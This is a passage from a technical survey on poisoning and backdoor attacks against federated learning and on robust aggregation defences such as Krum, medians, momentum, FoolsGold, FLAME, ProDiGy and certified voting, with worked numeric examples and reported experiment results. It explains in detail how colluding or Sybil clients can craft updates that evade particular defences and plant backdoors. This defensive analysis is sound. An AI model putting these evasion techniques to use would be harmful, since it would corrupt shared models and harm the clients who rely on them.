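Distinct objectives help the server here partly because two of the attackers' four values lie on each side of the honest mean. If the attackers send −1, −2, −3 and −4 instead, the median is still 0.5, because it depends only on how many values lie on each side of it. Krum returns 0.8 or 1.2, because the attackers' values are too far from one another. Attackers can therefore mislead the median if they all send values on the same side of the honest mean, but they have to agree on a value to mislead Krum.

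### Attacks within the honest spread

Early work on robust aggregation mostly assumed that an attacker needs large changes to do harm. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed that small, identical changes can also do harm. They trained image classifiers with 51 clients whose data were alike. The malicious clients all sent the same vector, which differed from the estimated honest mean by a fixed number of standard deviations in every parameter. The attackers could estimate the mean and standard deviations from their own data.

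Without an attack, Krum reached 59.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With 20% of clients malicious and a shift of one standard deviation, Krum lost 66% of that accuracy, Bulyan lost 52% of its own, the trimmed mean 45% and the plain mean 28%. With only 5% of clients malicious, Krum still lost 33%.

Krum did worst because the malicious updates were identical, which gave them lower scores than the honest updates. Let $v$ be the variance of an honest update, summed over all parameters. Two independent honest updates are at a squared distance of about $2v$. A malicious update shifted by one standard deviation in every parameter is also about $2v$ from each honest one, so it does not look like an outlier. With ten attackers among 51 clients, each score covers 39 neighbours. An honest update scores about $78v$, while a malicious one scores about $60v$ because nine of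 its neighbours are at distance zero.

The damage also depends on how much honest updates vary. In a separate test without any defence, Baruch and colleagues shifted every client's parameters by half a standard deviation. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.0% on handwritten digits, but from 59.6% to 28.4% on the photographs, where honest updates vary more and half a standard deviation is therefore a larger shift.

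Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, examined the aggregate's direction rather than its distance from the honest mean, because an aggregate within the permitted error can point the wrong way when the gradient is small. In their example, three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which is 0.2 from the honest mean and within the limit that $\kappa=2$ allows, but it has the wrong sign.

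Xie and colleagues proved that this can happen with the largest malicious minority whenever the gradient in every coordinate is smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{n-f-1}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of honest updates. Training eventually meets this condition, because gradients shrink while sampling noise remains. They stress that the earlier theorems are correct, but guarantee only a bounded distance. Their experiments used close to the maximum number of attackers: 12 of 25 clients against the median and 11 of 25 against Krum.

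### Attackers who imitate an honest client

Attackers can do harm by copying honest updates. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), five malicious clients out of 25 copied the updates of one honest client in every round. Each copy is a valid honest update, so inspecting its contents cannot expose it. The attackers do have to coordinate so that they all copy the same client.

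Copying does little harm when clients have similar data, since every honest update is then roughly right. When data differ, the copied client gains influence at the expense of the others. In a plain average its share rises from 5% of the honest clients' weight to 24% of the total. In Krum and the medians, six identical updates can outweigh the scattered updates of everyone else. The accuracies on handwritten digits were:

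| Rule | Similar data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Centered clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% |

If Krum returns the copied update, it returns exactly what an honest client sent, so it satisfies convex validity, the strictest validity condition described earlier. Accuracy can still collapse because the same client's data shape the model round after round.

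The robust rules also lose accuracy on uneven data when nobody attacks. In another test, all clients were honest but some digits were much rarer than others. The plain mean reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. The models trained with the robust rules had learned mainly the common digits. A robustness test needs a run without attackers, because otherwise a drop in accuracy caused by the rule may be mistaken for an effect of the attack.

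### How small errors add up

The attackers in these experiments shift the aggregated gradient by the same small amount in every round. Suppose this shift is $-b$ and the loss is $\tfrac{\mu}{2}w^2$, which is lowest at $w=0$ and has gradient $\mu w$. The model stops moving where $\mu w=b$, at $w=b/\mu$. With $b=0.2$ and $\mu=0.1$, it settles at 2. If the loss is ten times flatter, the same shift moves it to 20.

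Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that no method without memory can avoid this problem. Their theorem covers every algorithm whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the clients' updates within each round. Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean all have this property. For any such algorithm there is a training problem on which the expected loss stays above the minimum by an amount of order

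$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\delta$ is the malicious share, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one client's gradient noise and $\mu$ is the curvature of the loss. More rounds do not reduce this error.

Memory helps because averaging over many rounds shrinks honest noise but leaves a deliberate bias in place. In a single round, about one honest value in six is at least one standard deviation above the mean. Over 100 rounds, the average of an honest client's values has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a client whose average is still 1 is ten standard deviations from the mean.

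### Momentum as a defence

Momentum, in which clients send running averages of their gradients, puts this idea into practice. If the noise is independent from round to round and the averages have been running for a while, their standard deviation is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the previous average. For $\beta=0.9$ this is $0.23\sigma$, and for $\beta=0.99$ it is $0.07\sigma$. Attackers who want to stay within one standard deviation of the honest updates must then make their push fourteen times smaller. In the quadratic example, the model would settle fourteen times closer to the best value.

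Experiments with similar client data support this. In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five of them malicious. With $\beta=0.99$, training with the robust rules that met their criterion reached about the same accuracy as training without attackers. This held against the attacks of Baruch and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues, and against reversed updates and reversed labels. With $\beta=0$, the attack of Baruch and colleagues could do serious damage.

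However, momentum is a running average, and with $\beta=0.99$ it includes gradients from roughly the last hundred rounds, when the model was different. A larger $\beta$ makes the honest clients agree more closely but takes their average further from the current gradient, so Farhadkhani and colleagues have to balance the two effects in their proof.

Their proof also assumes that all honest clients draw data from the same source. Momentum reduces sampling noise but not lasting differences between clients. If the noise has standard deviation 1 and the lasting differences have standard deviation 0.5, setting $\beta=0.99$ reduces the spread of honest updates from 1.12 to 0.51. Without the lasting differences, the spread would fall to 0.07. If the clients are hospitals with very different patients, momentum leaves most of the spread in which an attacker can hide.

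The attackers must also keep the same identities across rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if different clients can be malicious in each round, their lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. They suggest registering participants in advance. An operator that lets anyone join cannot rely on momentum, because an attacker can drop an identity with a suspicious record and create a new one.

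Momentum also works better with some rules than with others. Karimireddy and colleagues combined it with centered clipping, using the previous round's aggregated momentum as the reference point. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) showed that attackers can exploit this reference point because the server broadcasts it, and redesigned both 2019 attacks to get past the defence. In the experiments of Farhadkhani and colleagues, $\beta=0.99$ protected centered clipping against the attack of Baruch and colleagues but made it much worse against reversed labels. A test should therefore use the same rule and $\beta$ that the operator plans to deploy, with attackers who know both.

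### What mixing can and cannot do

Mixing updates reduces the lasting differences between honest clients that momentum leaves in place. Bucketing, a form of mixing, averages updates in random groups of $s$, which divides the honest variance by about $s$. The groups change every round, so no honest client remains an outlier for long. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved that, after bucketing, the squared error of Krum and the geometric median falls in proportion to the malicious share. The proof for Krum requires that share to be below one quarter.

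The drawback is that one malicious update can contaminate a whole group's average. Allouah and colleagues note that in the worst case every malicious update lands in a different group, which multiplies the malicious share by the group size, $s$. With five attackers among 25 clients, groups of two give 13 averages, of which up to five (38%) are contaminated. Groups of three give nine averages, so five contaminated ones would be a majority.

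Nearest-neighbour mixing avoids random groups, but the updates of aligned attackers can be among an honest client's nearest neighbours. In the example with four attackers at 0.3, mixing replaces each update with the average of the seven closest. The four malicious updates and the honest 0.2 and 0.5 all become 0.39, because they share the same seven neighbours. Six of the eleven mixed updates are then identical, so both Krum and the median return 0.39. Without mixing, Krum returned 0.3 and the median returned 0.5, so mixing slightly improves Krum's result but worsens the median's.

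Adding mixing to a median can make the result worse when a large group of attackers, here 36% of the clients, agrees on a value near the edge of the honest clients' range. The example does not show that mixing usually fails, since it helped every rule in the 2023 experiments described earlier.

### Is an update close to the honest ones harmless?

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) propose a different defense against attackers whose updates stay close to those of honest clients. Their server learns how much weight to give each client while it trains the model. A client's score rises if its gradient agrees with the weighted sum of all gradients at a trial model, and falls as the loss it reports for that model rises. The server keeps the highest-scoring clients and gives the others no weight.

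They argue that this leaves an attacker with two poor options. If an update conflicts with the honest direction, the client's score falls and the client soon loses its weight. A client can keep its weight by following the honest direction, but such an attack is "inherently weak" because it moves the model almost where the honest clients would have moved it. Capping each client's weight at $1/(n-f)$ further reduces the attacker's influence.

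Their experiments used 200 clients, 10% to 40% of them malicious. When 40% of clients reversed labels on CIFAR-10, the learned weights gave 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for Bulyan, the next best method. However, those 80 attackers are far more than Bulyan's guarantee covers. Against the attack of Baruch and colleagues, the method did about as well as the strongest alternatives, and even plain averaging did relatively well.

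The limit on each client's weight does little to constrain a large group of attackers. If $n-f$ clients share the whole weight and none may exceed $1/(n-f)$, each must receive exactly that amount, so the method reduces to choosing which $f$ clients to drop. With 80 attackers among 200 clients, the server keeps 120 clients, and if all the attackers pass as honest, they hold two thirds of the weight. With 20 attackers, they would hold 11%. Parsa and colleagues say that $n$ is usually much larger than $f$, and their argument is much stronger when it is.

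The proven error bound is also loose. Let $H$ be the typical difference between an honest client's expected gradient and the honest average. With 20 attackers among 200 clients, the bound is at least twelve times $H$, so it ensures the right direction only while the average gradient is longer than the bound.

### Backdoors from small changes

Backdoors are a natural test of the claim that closeness to the honest mean limits harm. In one version of Baruch and colleagues' attack, 12 of 51 clients tried to make the model assign one label to any image with a bright square in the corner. These malicious clients kept every parameter of their update within 0.2 standard deviations of the honest mean, at least five times closer than a typical honest update.

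| Rule | Backdoor success, digits | Backdoor success, photographs | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 36.9% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 51.9% |

The attack lowered accuracy by four to eight points from 59.6%, a loss that an operator who did not know what to expect might overlook, while the backdoor worked on more than 80% of triggered images. An update can therefore be very close to the honest ones and still do great harm.

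The first row of the table, however, partly supports Parsa and colleagues. The plain mean diluted the malicious updates with 39 honest ones, and the backdoor mostly failed. A method that averages many clients at capped weights should benefit from the same dilution as long as attackers are few. But dilution protects only against small changes. When Baruch and colleagues allowed larger changes on the digits, the backdoor succeeded on every triggered image under the plain mean.

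Parsa and colleagues included a backdoor among their attacks, but they evaluated the method by its test accuracy and how well it detected malicious clients, neither of which measures whether a backdoor works. An assessor who wants to rely on the method should ask for the attack success rate against attackers who keep their updates close to the honest mean.

### One per cent of clients with a common target

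In 2025, Lai and colleagues tested an attack that combines a backdoor with steady accumulation. One of their datasets has about a million short texts divided among 5,600 clients, 56 (1%) of which were compromised. The server sampled each client with 1% probability, so a round averaged 56 clients, 0.56 of them compromised. More than half of the rounds contained no compromised client, and honest clients were virtually certain to be the majority in every round.

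With so few attackers in a round, it matters little whether their updates align within that round. Their effects add up across rounds because every compromised client the server selects pushes toward the same backdoored model. Honest clients have different data, so their updates point in many directions and partly cancel out.

How few attackers can prevail depends on how strongly honest clients resist. Suppose all updates have the same length and the server averages them. If honest updates lean against the attackers' direction at an angle $\theta$, a malicious share $p$ outweighs them along that direction when

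$$p\ge(1-p)\cos\theta .$$

This takes a third of the clients at 60 degrees, 15% at 80 degrees, and less than 2% at 89 degrees. Lai and colleagues derived a similar threshold but approximated the cosine by $1-\theta^2/2$, with $\theta$ in radians. Their formula gives a negative number of attackers beyond about 81 degrees, where scattered updates in a large model tend to lie.

With 1% of clients compromised, the average attack success rate on the handwritten-character dataset was 91% without a defence. The defences they tested either failed or cost too much:

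- Norm bounding left success rates as high as 92%, and clipping with added noise as high as 89%.
- Krum and a method that adjusts the learning rate by how far clients agree did reduce the backdoor, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 25% and 62% on average.
- Norm bounding or added noise worked better in combination with one form of personalised training, in which each client adapts the shared model to its own data. Even then the backdoor affected more than 60% of honest clients.

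These results show a gap in the argument that aligned updates are weak. The compromised clients stayed within the normal range of angles and lengths without following the honest average, and standard statistical tests found no significant difference between them and honest clients. When honest updates are scattered, their typical angle to the average is close to 90 degrees, so an update can look ordinary while pushing almost entirely in a direction the attacker chooses.

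Scatter also weakens the premise behind learned weights. Parsa and colleagues expect honest gradients to form a coherent group and malicious ones to stand out from it. When attackers share a target and honest clients have very different data, the malicious clients may be the most coherent group, and the server could drop unusual honest clients instead. Lai and colleagues did not test learned weights, the medians, the trimmed mean or mixing, so it is not known whether any of them would have stopped this attack.

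Differences between clients' data mattered less than the theory might suggest. Making the data far more alike reduced the average attack success rate only from 83% to 80%. Attackers who pursue a fixed target for many rounds apparently still do well when honest clients agree more.

Differences between clients mattered more for which clients the backdoor affected. On the handwritten characters, Lai and colleagues ranked honest clients by the sum of their ordinary accuracy and their attack success rate. The backdoor worked on 98% of triggered inputs for the top 1% of clients, but on only 32% for the bottom half. The top clients' mix of labels most resembled the attackers'. Some gap is inevitable because the ranking uses the success rate, but the link with similar data is separate evidence that the risk is uneven. With 0.5% of clients compromised, the average success rate was much lower, but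 the rate among the top quarter was still 86%. An average over all clients can therefore hide a backdoor that works reliably on a large minority of them.

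## Using similarity between updates to detect attackers

Attackers who share an objective tend to send similar updates, so a server can look for them by checking for unusual similarity. Sybil detection treats a dense group of updates as a sign that one attacker controls several clients, whereas Krum and most of the other rules described so far treat such a group as honest.

Each approach works only if its assumption about honest clients' data holds. When honest clients have similar data, their updates form the dense group and the attackers' updates are outliers, but when honest clients' data differ widely, the honest updates scatter and the Sybils' updates form the dense group.

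The server cannot distinguish these situations using only the updates. Suppose it receives twenty updates, ten nearly identical and ten pointing in unrelated directions. The similar updates could come from ten honest hospitals with similar patients, and the rest from ten unconnected attackers. Or the similar updates could come from ten Sybils, and the rest from ten honest phones with very different users.

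### How FoolsGold weights clients

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, proposed a defence called FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of clients whose updates are too similar. In each round the server works through five steps:

1. It adds each client's new update to the sum of that client's earlier ones. This sum is the client's history.
2. It computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between every two histories, counting the parameters that most affect the model's predictions more heavily.
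3. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other client, $v_i$. If $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$ when scoring client $i$. This correction protects honest clients that happen to resemble a Sybil, because the Sybil usually has an even closer twin.
4. It computes $\alpha_i = 1-\max_j c_{ij}$ from the corrected similarities, and divides every $\alpha_i$ by the largest one.
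5. It turns $\alpha_i$ into a weight, $\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}+0.5$, and replaces results below 0 with 0 and above 1 with 1.

The last step pushes weights towards 0 or 1. A client gets no weight if its $\alpha_i$ is below 0.38 and full weight if it is above 0.62.

Suppose there are three honest clients and two Sybils. The Sybils' histories have a similarity of 0.95. Honest client A has data related to the attackers' target, and its history has a similarity of 0.7 to both Sybils' histories. All other pairs have a similarity of 0.1.

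| Client | Highest similarity | After correction | Rescaled $\alpha$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| B and C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Each Sybil | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0 |

Without the correction, client A would also have a weight of zero.

FoolsGold needs no honest majority because a client's weight depends on how similar its updates are to those of its closest match, not on how many matches it has. An attacker who adds more Sybils only adds more clients with similar updates, and these get low weights too. The server also doesn't have to estimate $f$, the number of attackers.

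Instead, FoolsGold needs honest clients' updates to be less similar to one another than Sybils' updates are. Fung and colleagues also assume that at least one honest client has data for every class, and that the server can see each client's updates. As with momentum, clients must keep the same identity and take part regularly.

### Results from 2018

Fung and colleagues first showed how few Sybils can defeat a plain average. Ten honest clients each held images of a single handwritten digit, and the attackers labelled 1s as 7s. One attacker made the model misclassify 36% of 1s as 7s, and two attackers raised this to 96%. Honest clients outnumbered the two attackers five to one, but only one honest client had images of 1s.

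FoolsGold prevented this attack even when 990 Sybils joined the ten honest clients. With five Sybils, the attack success rate was at most 2% for every possible pair of digits. Multi-Krum failed once more than a third of the clients were Sybils, even though the researchers had given it the true number of Sybils.

Step 5 was essential against 990 Sybils. In the example above, each Sybil has a rescaled $\alpha$ of 0.06. If the server used that value as the weight, 990 such Sybils would have a combined weight of 55, far more than that of ten honest clients.

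The computation took less than 1.5 seconds for fifty clients, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, reproduced FoolsGold's protection against Sybils but ran out of memory when they increased the number of clients.

### Honest clients with similar data

FoolsGold can penalise honest clients for sending similar updates. Suppose the honest clients' updates all have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and a single attacker's update has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The attacker then has the largest $\alpha$, and the honest clients' rescaled values are about 0.1. FoolsGold therefore gives the attacker full weight and the honest clients none.

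Using histories can make this problem worse because, like momentum, they average out the noise that made honest clients look different. If two honest clients have the same underlying gradient and their updates have a similarity of 0.1 in one round, their histories after $T$ rounds have a similarity of about $T/(T+9)$, provided the gradient keeps roughly the same direction. This is 0.5 after nine rounds and 0.9 after 81. Only lasting differences between clients' data keep honest histories distinct, so FoolsGold relies on the same heterogeneity that weakens Krum and the medians.

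In the 2018 experiments, FoolsGold kept the attack success rate below 1% even when honest clients had evenly mixed data. Fung and colleagues attribute this to the noise in honest updates. They ran most of their experiments without histories, which may have hidden the problem.

In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) found that FoolsGold's performance differed sharply between datasets. On posts by different Reddit users, it identified the malicious clients perfectly and blocked the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, where each client held a random selection of photographs, every client it excluded was honest. The backdoor's success rate rose from 82% without a defence to 100% with FoolsGold, while accuracy fell from 90% to 52%.

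### Attackers without a twin

FoolsGold did worst in tests with one malicious client, because there was no other attacker whose updates could resemble that client's. In one backdoor test it stopped the attack but also penalised honest clients, and accuracy fell below 80%. Fung and colleagues recommend adding a rule that handles a small number of attackers. When five Sybils and a lone attacker acted at the same time, combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum ($f=1$) stopped both attacks, but neither defence did so alone.

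Sybils can also make their updates less similar on purpose. Fung and colleagues argue that this weakens the attack, because any part of an update that differs from the other Sybils' updates no longer pushes towards the shared target. They estimate that attackers who keep their similarity near zero need at least ten Sybils for every honest client that opposes them. Without a defence, they need only slightly more than one. But at the earlier estimate of $1 per fake client, ten Sybils cost $10, so this protects a system only if identities are expensive.

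The trade-off is also weaker for attackers who only want to ruin the model, since their updates don't have to point in a precise direction. Tertulino and colleagues tested such attackers on their hospital data, measuring performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. FoolsGold kept an AUC of 0.89, the same as without an attack, when identical Sybils made up as much as 60% of participants.

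The result reversed when five Sybils among fifteen participants varied their updates. The honest hospitals' updates were now more alike than the Sybils' updates, and the Sybils' share of the total weight rose from about a third to 100% within sixteen rounds. The AUC fell to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. This version of FoolsGold compared all parameters equally. The full method counts important parameters more heavily, which stopped a similar form of concealment in 2018, so it might have done better.

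The same study shows how defences based on opposite assumptions fail against opposite attacks. With ten honest hospitals and ten Sybils, the outcomes were:

| Rule | Identical Sybils | Slightly varied Sybils | Strongly varied Sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | failed | held | held |
| Coordinate-wise median | failed | failed | partly held |
| FoolsGold | held | held | failed |

Krum resisted varied Sybils even though half the participants were malicious, because the Sybils' updates were too far apart for any of them to have the lowest score. An attacker who knows which rule the server uses can choose the amount of variation that defeats it.

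### Keeping the larger cluster

FLAME assumes that the honest clients form the largest group. It measures the angle between each pair of clients' models and runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without knowing how many there are. FLAME accepts only a group containing more than half the clients and excludes everyone else. It then shortens long updates to the median length, averages the accepted updates, and adds random noise to weaken any remaining backdoor.

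The size requirement solves a problem with simpler methods that always divide clients into two groups and discard the smaller one, which excludes honest clients even when nobody attacks. Attackers can also evade these methods by sending some very unusual updates, which form the smaller group by themselves while the backdoored updates stay with the honest ones.

In the 2021 experiments, FLAME reduced the success rate of one common backdoor attack to zero on all three datasets while lowering accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points. It worked while fewer than half the clients were malicious, but failed once malicious clients were the majority, because the group it kept was then mostly malicious. *FL-PLAS* (2025) describes this as a general weakness of clustering defences. The newer method in *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated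 Learning* (2025) still uses the same size requirement, then tries to remove any backdoor that gets through.

Even with an honest majority, the accepted group can be mostly malicious. Suppose 40 of 100 clients are malicious and send similar updates, while the 60 honest clients are scattered. The smallest group FLAME can accept has 51 members. If it contains all 40 attackers and the 11 honest clients nearest to them, 78% of its members are malicious. In the worst case, attackers are a majority of the accepted group once they make up slightly more than a quarter of all clients.

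Something similar happened in one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests. The attackers controlled 80 of 200 clients and varied how much of their data they poisoned, which filled the gap between malicious and honest updates. Clustering alone excluded only honest clients, two thirds of the clients it kept were malicious, and the backdoor worked every time. Adding clipping and noise reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero.

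The noise therefore matters as much as the clustering, but it can reduce accuracy. In another test with 40 attackers among 100 clients, noise alone removed the backdoor completely only at a level that lowered accuracy from 100% to 54%. After clustering and clipping, a tenth of that noise was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%. The proof that noise removes backdoors covers only linear models, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental.

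Some newer defences use a criterion other than size to choose which cluster of clients to keep. *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (2025) keeps the cluster most similar to the current global model. This avoids counting clients, but if the global model already contains a backdoor, the malicious clients may be the most similar to it. *MARS* (2025) scores each client's model for signs of a backdoor and divides the clients into two clusters. It keeps both clusters if their scores are close, and otherwise only the one with the lower scores. It therefore depends on how well the score detects backdoors, including new ones.

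### Combining both in ProDiGy

*ProDiGy* combines the two uses of similarity in one rule. Let $d_{k,i}$ be the squared distance from client $k$'s update to its $i$-th nearest neighbour. The first score rewards closeness:

$$p_k=\frac{1}{\sum_{i=f}^{n-f-1} d_{k,i}} .$$

The sum leaves out the nearest $f-1$ neighbours, so a group of $f$ attackers gains nothing from being close together. It also leaves out the farthest $f$, which may be attackers trying to lower an honest client's score. The second score penalises suspicious similarity:

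$$q_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\lVert\mu_k\rVert},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of client $k$'s update and its $f-1$ nearest neighbours. The server multiplies the two scores, discards the $f$ clients with the lowest products and averages the rest, using the products as weights.

In the earlier example with four attackers at 0.3 and an honest mean of 1.0, each attacker's nearest neighbours are the other attackers, so $\sigma_k$ is zero and ProDiGy discards all four. It returns about 0.65, compared with 0.3 for Krum and 0.5 for the median. The result is still below the honest mean because the attackers, though discarded, raise the closeness score of the honest client that sent 0.5, and that client gets nearly half the total weight.

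Under these formulas, whether a dense group counts as suspicious depends on its size. With $n=20$ and $f=6$, a very tight group of six to thirteen clients gets products near zero, because its members have almost no variation around them but are far from some of the neighbours in the first sum. A tight group of fourteen or more gets high products, because its members are close to all the neighbours in that sum.

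ProDiGy therefore resolves the conflict only when honest clients are the majority and the server has a fairly accurate estimate of $f$. At $f=n/2$ the first sum contains no terms, so the score is undefined. If the server sets $f$ to 8 when there are six attackers, six are too few to make the second score zero. ProDiGy can also penalise honest clients. In this example, seven hospitals with nearly identical patients would look like colluding attackers.

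Within those limits, ProDiGy performs well in experiments. In one test on CIFAR-10, three of ten clients were malicious and the clients' data differed greatly. ProDiGy's lowest accuracy across five attacks was 61%, while the lowest accuracies of five other robust rules, all used with nearest-neighbour mixing, were between 10% and 24%.

ProDiGy's weakest results came when each attacker reversed its own update. Reversed updates differ from one another as much as honest ones do, and a reversed update can be closer to an honest update than another honest update is. With 30 attackers among 100 clients on handwritten characters, ProDiGy reached 79% accuracy, the other robust rules 81% to 83%, and plain averaging 87%. ProDiGy can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. In one such CIFAR-10 test with momentum, it reached 66% while the other rules reached 70% to 77%. It has no proven bound on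 its error, so an assessor can't compare it with other rules by $\kappa$.

### Measuring honest similarity first

Before choosing how to treat similar updates, an assessor should measure how similar the updates from known honest clients are. The pilot with trusted clients described earlier can supply the data. Clients should train for as many steps per round as they will in the real system. If the defence uses histories, the pilot should last long enough to show whether honest clients' histories grow more alike.

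FoolsGold uses each client's closest match, so an average similarity is not enough. A close match is more likely in a large population. If one honest pair in 1,000 is similar enough to cause a penalty, and pairs are independent, a client has about a 1% chance of belonging to such a pair among ten clients and a 63% chance among 1,000.

- If even the closest honest pairs have low similarity, the server can treat strong similarity as a sign of Sybils. For FoolsGold's standard settings, a reasonable limit is 0.38. The server still needs another rule for lone attackers.
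- If honest clients are generally similar, the server should not penalise similarity. Krum, FLAME or another rule that favours the larger group is more suitable, provided an honest majority is credible.
- If some honest clients are very similar and others are not, either approach will exclude honest clients. The operator should then rely more on checking identities, and test any similarity defence for the honest clients it excludes.

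The measurement describes only honest clients. Attackers can control how similar their own updates are, and where anyone can create identities freely, they can also control how many clients they have, so similarity should not be the only defence.

### When the server cannot see individual updates

All these methods require the server to compare clients' updates. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, prevents this. Operators use it because an individual update can reveal information about the client's data, such as whether it includes a particular record.

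Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the clients' updates, so it cannot compute similarities, find clusters or keep client histories. It also cannot run Krum or a median in the ordinary way. Fung and colleagues explicitly assume that the system does not use secure aggregation, so an operator cannot simply add FoolsGold to a system that does.

A private version of FLAME avoids this problem by using two servers. Each client splits its update into two shares that add up to the original and sends one to each server. The servers then jointly compute the distances, clusters and average without either seeing a whole update. This takes much more computation, so Nguyen and colleagues replaced HDBSCAN with a simpler clustering method. The private version also requires that the two servers not collude, because together they could reconstruct every update.

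## Allowing for attackers with distinct objectives

Attackers with different objectives tend to send different updates, so the malicious clients in a round may split into several groups. Honest clients can then form the largest group of similar updates, called an honest plurality, even if they make up less than half of the round. Some aggregation rules give good results under this condition, and in several experiments rival attackers spoiled one another's backdoors. Both effects depend on the attackers' choices, so they can improve a defence's results but cannot support a guarantee.

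### When the honest group is only the largest

Suppose ten clients take part in a round. Six are malicious. The other four are honest and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0. The server runs Krum with $f=3$, the highest value Krum's condition allows for ten clients. Each update's score is then the sum of squared distances to its five nearest neighbours.

If all six attackers send 5, each has five neighbours at distance zero and therefore a score of zero. The lowest honest score is 32.01, so Krum returns 5.

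Suppose the attackers have three different objectives, so that two send 5, two send −4 and two send 9. The best honest score is still 32.01, because an honest client has three honest neighbours close by and only two of the five distances in its score are to attackers. An attacker at 5 has only one partner, so four of its five distances are to clients in other groups, and its score rises from 0 to 64. Krum returns 1.0 even though 60% of the clients are malicious.

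Splitting into pairs does not always help the server, as two more arrangements show:

| Rule | All six send 5 | Pairs at 5, −4 and 9 | Pairs at 5, 9 and 13 | Pairs at 4, 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, $f=3$ | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 5 | 1.0 | 5 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean, $f=3$ | 4.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Plain mean | 3.4 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

With pairs at 5, 9 and 13, all the attackers are on the same side of the honest updates, so their disagreement makes no difference to the median, as in the earlier example. Krum still returns 1.0, because the pairs are as far from one another as the nearest pair is from the honest clients.

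Krum also fails when the pairs are at 4, 5 and 6. An attacker at 5 has its partner at distance 0 and the other four attackers at distance 1, so its score is 4. The attackers have three different objectives, but their updates are close enough together that they effectively form one group of six. An honest plurality therefore helps Krum only if the attackers' groups are far apart compared with their distance from the honest clients.

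### Voting among separately trained models

Voting uses a plurality more directly. The server divides the clients into groups and trains a separate model in each group. Every model then classifies each new input, and the final prediction is the class with the most votes.

Suppose attackers control 12 of 20 models, and the other 8 all vote for the correct class. If the 12 corrupted models all vote for the same wrong class, the correct class loses by 8 votes to 12. If they split into four groups of three, and each group votes for a different wrong class, the correct class wins with 8 votes, while each wrong class gets 3.

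Voting can also provide a certificate, a proven lower limit on accuracy that holds whatever a given number of malicious clients do. Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *CARVY-FL*, build on an earlier certified voting method called FLCert. Each client belongs to one group, so a malicious client can corrupt at most one model. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the margin on input $x$ when all clients are honest, meaning the votes for the correct class minus the votes for the strongest wrong class. (The margin is one lower if a tie would go to the wrong class.)

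In the worst case, a malicious client turns a vote for the correct class into a vote for the strongest wrong one, which reduces the margin by two. The correct class is therefore sure to win against $m$ malicious clients if

$$\Delta(x)\ge 2m .$$

Certified accuracy for $m$ is the share of test inputs that satisfy this condition. If 17 of 20 models vote correctly and the other three agree on a wrong class, the margin is 14 and the certificate covers seven malicious clients.

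The factor of two comes from assuming that all attackers support the same wrong class. If instead at most $g$ of the $m$ corrupted models vote for any one class, the correct class can still lose $m$ votes, but no wrong class gains more than $g$, so the margin falls by at most $m+g$. For 20 models that would all have voted correctly, 12 attackers in groups of three, each group voting for a different wrong class, reduce the margin by 15, from 20 to 5. The certificate still covers at most ten attackers, because the server cannot keep $g$ small.

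### Forming the groups

*CARVY-FL* mainly adds a way to form groups when clients' data differ. In the experiments, each of 100 clients held images from only two of ten classes, so a randomly formed group could lack several classes. To avoid this, the server has every client train briefly, clusters the resulting updates to estimate which clients have similar data, and assigns one client from each cluster to each group. This gave 20 groups of five clients, each group covering all ten classes.

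On handwritten digits, with 50 training images per client, the certified accuracies were:

| Grouping | Accuracy with no attackers | Most attackers with at least 80% certified | Most attackers with at least 60% certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client from each cluster (*CARVY-FL*) | 90.2% | 5 | 9 |
| Random (FLCert) | 89.7% | 2 | 3 |

Putting clients with similar data in the same group gave only 26.7% even without attackers, because each model had learned just two digits.

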